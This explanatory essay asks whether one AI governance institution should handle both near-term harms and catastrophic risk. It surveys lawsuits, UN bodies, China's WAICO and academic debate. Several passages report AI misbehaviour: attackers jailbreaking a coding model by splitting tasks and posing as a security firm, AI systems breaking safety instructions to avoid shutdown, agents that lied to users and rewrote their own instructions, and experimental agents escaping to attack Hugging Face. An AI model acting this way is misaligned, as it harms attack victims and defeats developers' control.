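# Should One AI Governance Institution Handle Both Near-Term Harms and Catastrophic Risk?

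## What does it mean to put near-term harms and catastrophic risk under one institution?

AI governance consists of the laws, standards and institutions that governments and others use to try to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns harm AI already causes, such as discrimination, fraud, lost jobs and dangerous advice. Another part concerns possible events that would be far worse, such as an attack with a weapon that AI helped design, or a system its makers can no longer control. Whether one institution should handle both is an open question, especially at the international level, where many of the bodies now working on AI began with another purpose.

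In 2023 Derek Mobley, a job seeker, sued Workday, which sells hiring software, claiming that its AI screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for job discrimination, backed him. In May 2025 a federal court in San Francisco let the age claim go ahead for applicants aged 40 or over across the country (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025). More than 15,000 people have since joined (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026), and in November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the group. The company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions", since each customer switches on and configures the tools. The court has yet to decide whether the tools discriminated against anybody, and much of the dispute so far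 has been over who is legally responsible for them. The judge did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, but agreed that it could be the employers' "agent", because they had plausibly delegated the rejection of candidates to it (Akin Gump, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026).

The other case began in September 2025, when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, noticed suspicious activity in its coding tool. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a group that the company judged to be Chinese and state-sponsored had used the tool against roughly thirty targets worldwide, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a few. The attackers picked the targets, then got past the model's safeguards by splitting the job into harmless-looking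 pieces and telling the model that it worked for a security firm. The model then did 80 to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each attack. Anthropic banned the accounts, warned the victims and worked with the authorities. Other AI-enabled attacks have followed. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that on December 5, 2026 the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns against government, police and other critical sectors since at least October. It also reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks with automated AI tools.

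The hiring dispute went to a court and an anti-discrimination agency, which applied laws older than the software, while the cyberattack went to a company's security staff and the authorities. These seem to be jobs for different people, but in both cases a customer or an intruder used a developer's product, and someone outside the developer has to understand the product well enough to say who is responsible for what it did.

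### Two kinds of risk

Near-term harms are economic and social damage that AI already causes or is about to cause, usually in many separate cases. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI contributes to death or disruption on a very large scale, through misuse, accident or loss of human control.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text of California's Senate Bill 53 in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation, sets a numerical threshold for catastrophic harm. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars in property damage. It must also involve a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time (the statute's test is more than 10^26 computing operations in training). The model must have either given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out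 a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

The statute covers only harm from a "single incident". If a biased hiring tool cost a million applicants a thousand dollars each in wages, the billion-dollar loss would fall outside the statute because it came from a million separate decisions, none of them an emergency. The 2025 cyberattack does not clearly qualify either. Anthropic reported stolen data, not deaths or a billion-dollar loss, and people still chose the targets. The attack belongs with catastrophic risk because the same method might damage a power grid or a hospital network.

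The definition of catastrophic risk contains no date, but people often call it "long-term". In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) found that writers on AI ethics used "near-term" and "long-term" for four different things: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain they are, and how extreme. Harms are often near-term in one sense and long-term in another. An automated attack on a hospital network would be extreme, but the FBI is already warning about the tools. Prunkl and Whittlestone also ask whether the injustices caused by biased algorithms, an ordinary present-day technology, could have very long-lasting or even irreversible consequences for inequality.

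Job loss is perhaps the clearest example of a slow harm. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies from the United States and Denmark that found no effect of AI on overall employment, and others that found falling employment among early-career workers in the most exposed occupations. They expect the evidence to emerge gradually. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades" and treats readiness for catastrophe as a separate question. If he is right, an agency with a five-year mandate for near-term harms could close before most of the economic disruption arrives.

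More technical terms can be ambiguous too. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" for the effects of widespread AI use on jobs and human autonomy, while the EU's AI Act uses it for the risk of large-scale harm from general-purpose models. Two officials could agree that a new institution should cover systemic risk but have quite different institutions in mind.

### Scope, function and level

The phrase "one institution" conflates three choices. The first is scope, or which risks the institution covers. Here, an integrated body is one institution with authority over both near-term harms and catastrophic risk. The second is function. An institution may assess evidence, set standards, monitor companies, enforce rules or respond to emergencies, and few do all five. The third is whether the institution is national or international.

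California handles near-term harms and catastrophic risk at the same level of government but through separate agencies, so it has no integrated body. Its Civil Rights Department is responsible for biased hiring tools. Rules in force since October 2025 clarify that an automated decision system may break the state's existing discrimination law, and they require employers to keep the relevant records for at least four years, as the California Civil Rights Council announced in *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). The council gives the example of a tool that rejects women because it mimics a company's mostly male workforce. Under SB 53, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the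 developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The *International AI Safety Report* is almost the opposite arrangement. More than 100 experts contribute to it, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. Its scope is fairly integrated, since a single document covers scams and lost jobs as well as biological weapons and loss of control, but its function is very narrow. It assesses evidence and makes no policy recommendations, let alone rules. The 2025 edition also included bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. For 2026, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the work of the United Nations' new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. A complaint like Mobley's therefore fits the subject matter of the 2025 edition better than that of the 2026 edition.

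A person can therefore consistently want one international panel of scientists to study every kind of risk and also want national civil rights agencies to keep handling hiring cases.

### Regimes and regime complexes

A new international institution for AI would join several others that already have some claim to the subject. Political scientists use the term regime for the set of principles, rules and decision procedures that states accept in one area of international relations. *The Rise of International Regime Complexity* (Alter and Raustiala, 2018) gives air traffic control as an example of a simple regime, since every state gains from following the same procedures. Most subjects are divided among several institutions. Fragmentation is the division of a subject among institutions that differ in scope, membership and rules. Overlap occurs where two or more of them can claim authority over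 the same question. A regime complex, a term that Raustiala and David Victor coined in 2004, is a set of partly overlapping institutions that govern the same subject with no agreed hierarchy among them.

A restaurant kitchen shows what the last condition adds. The health inspector wants the back door shut to keep out flies, and the fire inspector wants it open as a way out. Responsibility for the kitchen is fragmented because the inspectors work for different offices with different rulebooks, and their authority overlaps at the back door. In a town this is only a nuisance, since a court or the council can decide whose order counts. Without either, the owner would have two valid orders and nobody to choose between them, and would probably obey whichever inspector was easier to deal with. States in a regime complex are in roughly that position, and political scientists call it forum shopping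 when they choose the authority that suits them.

Refugee policy is a real example. The UN refugee agency and the 1951 convention are at its centre, but human rights treaties, labour migration agreements, development agencies and the Security Council also affect what happens to refugees. Alter and Raustiala think the number of institutions and agreements matters less than the lack of any accepted way to rank them. They also point out that two institutions with the same member states may interpret the same rule differently if economists staff one and civil society groups participate heavily in the other. Two AI bodies would probably differ in the same way if one were full of security specialists and the other full of labour lawyers.

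*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) defines centralisation as the degree to which a single global institution houses the coordination, oversight or regulation of a set of AI issues. It places trade near the centralised end of this scale. The World Trade Organization (WTO) oversees most trade under common principles, such as equal treatment of all members, and its rules are so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with them.

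Environmental treaties are closer to the other end. There are hundreds of them, and none has to give way to the UN Environment Programme when they overlap. As a result, one treaty can undermine another. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons. These are potent greenhouse gases, so the protocol worked against the climate treaties until states amended it decades later.

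How centralised an institution is does not determine which risks it covers. Cihon and colleagues note that a central institution might take on only some AI issues, such as cyberwarfare and autonomous weapons, or might govern computing hardware instead. A world agency for catastrophic AI risk alone would be highly centralised but not integrated, because it would leave out near-term harms.

Some object that AI is too mixed a collection of technologies for any one body to govern. Cihon and colleagues answer that energy and the environment also have unclear boundaries, and governments run ministries for both. The comparison shows that an institution can govern a loosely defined field, but not that the same institution should handle both biased hiring and biological weapons.

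### Six criteria

Six criteria matter most for judging whether an integrated body would do better than a patchwork one, and the majority come from Cihon and colleagues' reading of the history of other regimes.

*Coverage of risks* refers to whether every serious risk has an institution responsible for it. In 2020, Cihon and colleagues found no clear coverage of AI-enabled cyberwarfare in international law.

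*Speed* includes both the time it takes to set up an institution and the time it then takes to act. The two opening cases moved at very different speeds. Mobley sued in 2023, and the hearing on a class action is due in March 2027, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Anthropic mapped the cyberattack in ten days, and even that now looks slow. The FBI wants victims' systems to revoke stolen credentials automatically, with staff reviewing the response afterwards, according to Constantin's *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (2026).

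*Participation* covers which states join, especially those with leading AI companies, and whether poorer states and civil society groups can afford to attend. It tends to conflict with strictness, since an agreement that requires little of its members is easier to join. *Consistency of rules* means that a government or company should not have to break one set of rules to follow another. The ozone and climate treaties lacked this consistency.

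*Resistance to capture* refers to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of those it regulates. Both arrangements are vulnerable to it, because lobbyists can concentrate on a single body, and a patchwork of bodies favours whoever can pay to send people to every meeting.

*Balance of attention* is whether both kinds of risk get a reasonable share of staff, money and political time. Prunkl and Whittlestone describe an older dispute between one camp that regards worry about advanced AI as a distraction from real problems and another in which some believe the risks from advanced AI dwarf everything near-term. In an integrated body, the two camps would compete for one budget under one director, while with separate bodies they would still compete, but in parliaments and finance ministries.

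## Which international bodies deal with AI now, and how far do they overlap?

In spring 2023, three co-founders of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, proposed a world agency to govern "superintelligence", or AI far more capable than people. They modelled it on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, soon supported the idea. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) instead predicted "something less elegant", a regime complex of several institutions with different functions. That prediction has held up well. At the end of 2026, no worldwide body has binding authority over AI in general, but more than a hundred institutions deal with it in some way.

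### Principles, codes and a treaty

The older bodies mostly write principles. The OECD, a group of mainly rich democracies, adopted AI principles in 2019, and the G20 countries committed to principles drawn from them. In November 2021 all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. The OECD and UNESCO texts deal chiefly with near-term harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and neither is legally binding.

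The G7, a group of seven large, rich democracies, covered both kinds of risk in the voluntary code of conduct that its Hiroshima Process produced in October 2023 for organisations developing advanced AI. A company that follows the code checks whether its model could help somebody build a biological or nuclear weapon, and whether the model discriminates. The G7 has no permanent staff to follow up, so the OECD collects the companies' reports. This kind of overlap seems harmless, since one institution only does administrative work for the other.

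The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is larger than the EU and separate from it, went further and wrote a treaty on AI. States that join must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities use AI. Canada, Israel and Japan have signed alongside European states, and the EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy* in the Dutch Treaty Database. The treaty mainly covers near-term harms and excludes national defence.

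The EU's AI Act is binding and covers both kinds of risk. It sets rules for hiring software and for general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm. But it is the law of 27 states that already share a court and a parliament, so it is a poor guide to what the rest of the world could agree on.

### Summits, testers and weapons talks

In November 2023, Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, which gave catastrophic risk a prominent forum of its own. The United States and China both signed the declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm from frontier models. Later hosts widened the agenda. After summits in Seoul and Paris, India held the next one in February 2026 and called it the AI Impact Summit. The summits have no charter that fixes their scope, so each host can shift the agenda from catastrophic risk to its own priorities.

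The summits did produce some longer-lasting work, including the *International AI Safety Report*, which came out of Bletchley. Several governments also set up AI safety institutes to test frontier models, and in November 2024 the United States launched an international network of these institutes with ten members. The network focuses mainly on the science of testing for dangerous capabilities, but one of its first priorities was a near-term harm, fake audio and images.

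States discuss military AI in separate talks. Since 2014, they have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty on especially cruel or indiscriminate arms. These discussions have spread from Geneva to New York, according to the 2026 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Guterres also published the first Secretary-General's report on military AI, and the General Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges on the subject in 2026. SIPRI judges that many of the conversations are still exploratory.

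Several sets of international principles address the same problem, but there is almost no international machinery for enforcement or emergencies. If the Workday hiring dispute had gone to the international level, a rejected applicant could have cited the OECD principles, UNESCO's recommendation, the G7 code and perhaps the Council of Europe convention, all of which oppose discrimination. None of the bodies behind them would have decided the case, and the convention leaves remedies to national law. If the 2025 cyberattack had gone to the same level, the banks and agencies that the attackers targeted would have found fewer relevant texts, mainly the G7 code and the summit declarations, and nobody with the power to order a developer to act.

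### More than a hundred institutions

The bodies above are only the best known. In *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Tallberg, Erman and colleagues complained that political scientists had studied uses of AI more than the emerging structure of global regulation. Three of them, Johannes Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg, then systematically mapped and coded more than a hundred institutions in *The Emerging Regime Complex for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

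Geith's *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex* applies the framework's four dimensions to data for 2015 to 2024. Scale is roughly how many institutions there are, and diversity is how much they differ in kind. Density is how much they overlap and how closely they are connected. Hierarchy is whether some outrank others. For example, the OECD's work on the G7 code affects density because it adds a connection between two institutions, but it does not place either above the other.

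The mapping found little or no hierarchy among the institutions, which were concentrated in Europe and only weakly differentiated by function, according to the summary in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026). The finding about function matters most for the choice between one body and many, because it means that many of the institutions are doing similar jobs. A hundred institutions might be a sensible division of labour if they had distinct roles, such as writing standards, testing models and handling emergencies.

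A count of institutions cannot show how much each one matters, because a large law and a short declaration each count as one. The data also end before the two most ambitious recent projects, a pair of UN bodies and a new organisation led by China.

### What the United Nations built

Guterres's interest in an agency first led him to convene a High-Level Advisory Body on AI in 2023, which published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. The committee looked at seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN, including the OECD principles and the Bletchley Declaration, and found that 118 countries, about three in five UN members, were party to none of them. Only the seven members of the G7 were party to all of them.

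The committee recommended a scientific panel, a global dialogue and measures to help poorer countries build their own AI capacity. It also considered an international agency but decided not to recommend one for now. Its members thought states might need an institution with powers to monitor and enforce if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. No agency followed, partly because the committee best placed to propose one had chosen to wait. Some analysts agree with that choice on principle. *Network architecture for global AI policy*, from the think tank Brookings, argues that consolidation is premature and that decentralised efforts suit a technology changing so fast.

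On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly created both the panel and the dialogue by consensus in a single resolution. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, whom the Assembly appointed in February 2026 from more than 2,600 applicants. No more than two may have the same nationality. Members serve as individuals and must disclose conflicts of interest, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel. The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and elected as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. That meeting was virtual, according to the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*. UN News' *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study* describes the members preparing for their first in-person meeting.

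The panel's mandate is to write an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It may also publish briefs on particular topics and update the General Assembly up to twice a year. It may not make rules or prescribe policy. Its preliminary report appeared on 1 July 2026, and the United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive one in 2027. The findings fall into seven domains:

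- AI science, advances and trajectories
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- economic implications
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) covers both near-term harms and catastrophic risks in its summary. It describes the spread of AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and deaths linked to chatbots that reinforce whatever a user already believes. It also discusses novices who might use AI for attacks involving biotechnology, and laboratory tests in which AI systems broke their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The panel warns that the gap between what AI can do and what people can control "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

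The panel's mandate is limited to "the non-military domain", a limit that may be hard to maintain. The panel could study a criminal gang's use of an AI agent to break into a hospital network. If an army used the same agent on the same network, the case would presumably belong to the weapons talks, although the software and the defences against it would be identical.

AI's rapid progress is another difficulty. The panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, it would double about two or three times between annual reports. The panel describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they act but may get it too late. Its topical briefs could help if the members can agree on them quickly.

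The panel's work is similar to that of the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio also chairs. The UN panel has had the wider scope since Bengio and colleagues narrowed the safety report's 2026 edition to frontier AI. The panel also considers how AI might help farmers and schools, and how it affects culture, human rights and the environment. Both still cover cyberattacks, jobs and loss of control. This duplication may be useful because the two have different backers. The UK's AI Security Institute provides the safety report's secretariat, whereas staff from the UN's digital technology office, UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union support the panel. A government that distrusts a British-supported report might accept one from a panel that the General Assembly appointed.

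In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, argues that the panel will give governments a shared basis of evidence only if it balances independence, expertise and political legitimacy. He treats this as the central problem.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is meant for governments to discuss the panel's findings. Every UN member may take part, together with companies, researchers and civil society groups, so it is open to the 118 countries that the older initiatives left out. The United Nations says the Dialogue's purpose is to share practices, make national approaches compatible and reduce inequality in access to AI, and that it is "not a regulatory or enforcement body". The UN scheduled the first substantive session for 6 and 7 July 2026 in Geneva, within a week of the panel's report. The second is due in New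 York in 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology for development.

Together, the panel and the Dialogue come closer than anything else at the global level to dealing with both near-term harms and catastrophic risk. But they only assess and discuss, and neither is an integrated body because neither has authority.

### China's new organisation

China also addressed the exclusion of poorer countries by proposing a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a plan that Premier Li Qiang announced in Shanghai in July 2025. In June 2026, shortly before WAICO was founded, Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, tried to work out where it would fit among fifteen international instruments and institutions.

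They read each one's public documents and gave a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 for its emphasis on each of several principles. They then combined five of these scores into one index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The index can run from −2, for a body that cares only about rights and safety, to +3, for one that cares only about the other three. They scored breadth of membership separately, from 0 for a narrow club to 1 for a body open to every state. A third score, formalization, counts how many of five things an institution has: a published charter, permanent staff, its own budget, rules for making decisions and a clear list of members. These are the results for WAICO and nine of the others:

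| Instrument or institution | Orientation | Breadth | Formalization (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO (as proposed) | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| UNESCO recommendation | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN Dialogue and panel | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Seoul summit | −0.5 | 0.55 | 2 |
| Bletchley summit | −1.0 | 0.60 | 2 |
| OECD principles | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| Network of safety institutes | −1.0 | 0.25 | 3 |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | −1.5 | 0.30 | 3 |
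| Council of Europe convention | −1.5 | 0.40 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

The study's main claim is that WAICO would fill a gap as a body that is open to any state, with no test of political values, and puts development first. Only China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, a declaration with no organisation behind it, scored similarly, at +1.5 with full breadth. None of the eight Western and like-minded bodies in the sample gave development the top score, while six of the other seven did. The Western group was also more formalized, averaging 3.4 against 1.9 for the rest.

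The index is less helpful for telling whether the same institution covers both kinds of risk, because it adds rights and safety together. The OECD principles and the Bletchley summit both score −1.0, although the OECD was mostly concerned with issues like fairness and Bletchley with frontier models. The formula also sets three principles against two, so a document that gave full weight to all five would score +1, the same as UNESCO. A positive score therefore need not mean that rights or safety come second.

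Fifteen cases are also too few to establish that a position is empty. Guey and colleagues chose prominent examples from four political blocs, so some clustering by bloc was likely from the start. They left out the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency open to all states that works on access to technology. They say it is a technical agency, not a general AI organisation, and would sit near the middle of the scale. That may be right, but UNESCO is only half a point from the Chinese initiative, and changing the judgement on one principle could close that gap. The researchers acknowledge that they have not yet tested whether independent coders would give the same scores.

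WAICO now exists, at least on paper. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that representatives of 29 countries, including China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and that Guterres told the conference there the next day that WAICO was a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative. Eight more countries soon joined. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, lists the 37 members by region: 16 in Asia (where it counts Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. The members include Brazil and South Africa, but not India or any G7 or EU country.

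By 9 November the organisation had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, a report by Cao and Sun (2026) for the state news agency Xinhua. The organisation was still being set up, but the agreement provides for a council to take decisions and a secretariat to carry them out, so the formalization score of 1 is already out of date.

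WAICO's stated aims are broad enough to include safety, but SESEC lists three practical priorities: training and technical help for developing countries, matching suppliers of AI with those who need it, and support for the UN's development goals. These don't include testing frontier models or responding to emergencies. For now WAICO looks more like a development agency than a regulator of either near-term harms or catastrophic risk.

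WAICO's members do not form a separate bloc either. Guey and colleagues predicted little overlap with the Global Partnership on AI, a Western-led group that has since merged with the OECD's AI work. The overlap does seem small so far, though Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both. Kenya, another WAICO member, was a founding member of the network of safety institutes. Georgia signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, which sets out duties on human rights and democracy, in September 2024 and later joined WAICO, which stresses national sovereignty. It has not had to choose between the two because WAICO has not yet issued any rules.

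## Do the two kinds of risk call for the same work?

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, each in their own state's courts and under its consumer protection law. The states were Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They mostly allege near-term harms, claiming that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to hurt themselves or others. But they also blame OpenAI for AI agents that hacked into other companies, lied to users and wrote themselves new instructions. Idaho's lawyers wrote of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it has built protections for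 children into ChatGPT. It also said that it was reviewing its misaligned models and had found nothing comparable to a July incident in which an agent hacked another AI company.

The states blame both sets of harms on the same conduct, accusing OpenAI of leading people to believe it tested ChatGPT adequately while it undermined safety for profit. If that is true, the same conduct produced both the chatbot that harmed teenagers and the agents that broke into computers, and a regulator who corrected it would reduce both risks. The remedies are harder to combine. The states want court orders to change ChatGPT, along with penalties and damages, which is ordinary work for a consumer protection office. Xinhua reports that some of them also want to restrict self-improving models unless somebody can demonstrate that the models are aligned with human values. A judge would then have to decide what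 counts as a demonstration, and AI researchers have not agreed on a test.

### Shared causes and shared tools

One argument for treating the risks together is that a general-purpose model has thousands of uses. The same model may advise a patient, sort job applications and write code that breaks into a bank. Anyone who wants to prevent harm from any of these uses has to deal with the same few developers, and would probably ask them for similar things.

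Testing is the clearest example of overlap. Before a release, one team could check both whether a model will encourage a suicidal teenager and whether it will explain how to make a pathogen. The team would use the same access and computers and much of the same method, though it would need a psychiatrist for the first check and a virologist for the second. Transparency duties also serve both purposes. If a developer has to publish how it tested a model and what dangers it found, a lawyer for injured users and a national security official can start from the same document.

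Research methods can also carry over from one problem to the other. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives the example of interpretability, the effort to understand why a model produces its outputs. Researchers concerned with social harms wanted models whose decisions people could follow. Others have since pursued the same aim to address existential risk, the risk of human extinction or irreversible decline, by studying the inner workings of much more powerful systems.

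Control of computing power is a weaker example. The largest models need enormous numbers of chips, so a government that tracks chips can find out who is training these models. Hiring software may need only a tiny fraction of that computing power. Chip controls would help with near-term harms from the largest models, such as those behind ChatGPT, but they would probably not have helped Derek Mobley, the job seeker who sued Workday.

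### An argument among researchers

People who study AI have argued for years, sometimes bitterly, about whether these are one problem or two. Sætra recounts that when prominent researchers signed public warnings about existential risk in 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and many other specialists in AI ethics attacked them. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh had already called the division a mistake in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019). They argued that people who worry about the long term should care about today's policies and collaborations, because these may affect what happens later, and that people who work on privacy and bias could use the other camp's forecasts and contingency planning.

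Some of the disagreement comes from the labels. Prunkl and Whittlestone cite a dispute that began when the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that superhuman AI could threaten humanity. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against him, citing a survey in which experts did not expect such systems soon. Two other researchers replied that Bostrom's argument never depended on the systems arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem today. Andrew Ng, another computer scientist, compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, where nobody has yet set foot. That comparison is harder to defend after July 2026, at least for loss of control on a small scale.

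Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, offered a way to cooperate without settling the argument. From constitutional law they borrowed the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people back the same measure for different reasons and leave the reasons unresolved. It suits cases where the underlying dispute will not end soon but a practical problem is urgent. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is one of their precedents. For AI they suggested four subjects:

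- norms about publishing research that others could misuse
- regulation of military AI
- measures against disinformation
- protection of citizens from surveillance and manipulation

For example, two people can both support caution about publication, one because they fear new tools for fraudsters and the other because they fear the open development of far more advanced systems.

Stix and Maas think a united AI field would have more influence. In 1975 biologists and lawyers met at Asilomar in California and set shared standards for recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. Nanotechnology researchers instead fell into a public feud in 2003. Stix and Maas think those researchers missed a chance to involve politicians in developing the technology responsibly, and warn that policymakers may come to see a divided AI field as a set of interest groups.

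Stix and Maas acknowledge that a new question may suddenly expose the old dispute behind such agreements, and that people may agree only on a phrase like "responsible AI development" that commits nobody to anything. They also call these agreements a stopgap, which makes them an awkward foundation for a permanent institution. Two camps can pass a testing law with a single vote, but a director who runs both missions has to decide every year which tests to fund, and will need the reasons that the agreement left out. Stix and Maas's argument therefore supports shared laws and tools better than it supports a shared agency.

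### When small harms add up

A stronger reason to keep the risks together is that near-term harms might lead to a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe. On the decisive route, a superintelligent system with the wrong goal acts abruptly, and humanity dies out or never recovers. On the accumulative route, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

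Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a story set in 2040. Fakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, governments watch everybody, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust official information, and governments are too busy at home to respond together. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. If institutions had been healthier, the blackouts might still have been terrible, but they might also have been temporary.

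Agencies with strictly divided mandates could miss this route. The labour ministry would see the unemployment, the privacy regulator would see the surveillance, and the cyber agency would see the attacks, and each might find its own part manageable. Kasirzadeh calls this "the risk fragmentation problem".

The story is a thought experiment with no probability attached. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and answers that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread quickly, but not that it can cause permanent collapse, because most economies recovered. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh proposes better monitoring and computer simulations to find the warning signs. Until researchers build these, officials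 would hardly know which numbers to watch.

The final shock is also a problem for the argument, because a simultaneous attack on power grids across three continents would be a catastrophe under almost any definition. An agency that handled only catastrophic risk would already be trying to prevent it, but might neglect the condition of the society that would have to survive it.

Kasirzadeh recommends central control for the decisive route, similar to nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring and a coordinated emergency response. For the accumulative route, the paper recommends a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share data, much as financial regulators do to catch risks to the whole system. A tiered framework would combine the two, and the paper does not conclude that one body should do everything. The bodies would have to exchange information, but they would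 not need the same director.

### Where the work differs

The two kinds of risk have more in common in their causes than in the daily work they require. Near-term harms leave a record of past cases. In the Workday dispute, for example, a statistician with the right data could compare the applicants the software rejected with those it passed. Large AI catastrophes have no such record, so officials have to rely on tests, forecasts and the occasional near miss. Stix and Maas point out that researchers disagree over whether the failures of today's systems are small versions of what more advanced ones might do. A court that requires proof of injury needs a different standard of evidence from an agency that has to act on a worrying test result.

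California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the July attack. According to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, agents running on experimental models got onto the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. The attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out safeguards while it experiments on its models and that it ignored or missed earlier signs of an escape. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reported in October that models also took unsanctioned actions against real people during its own cybersecurity tests.

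California is suing under a general business practices law and nuisance law, so old laws can apply to a loss of control. But the state sued months afterwards, and the models were experimental versions in a research environment. An agency that monitored only products on sale would have had nothing to inspect until the victim called.

Making companies pay afterward can do a lot to address near-term harms. Florida sued OpenAI in June and treated ChatGPT as a defective product, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. In August, Fortune reports, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims by nearly every state over social media's effects on children, and promised stronger protections on Facebook and Instagram. The threat of such payments may also make other companies more careful. But damages require a surviving victim, a working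 court and a company that can pay, and an engineered pandemic could cost far more than any developer owns. For catastrophes, the rules have to apply before a release or, as the July attack suggests, before a test.

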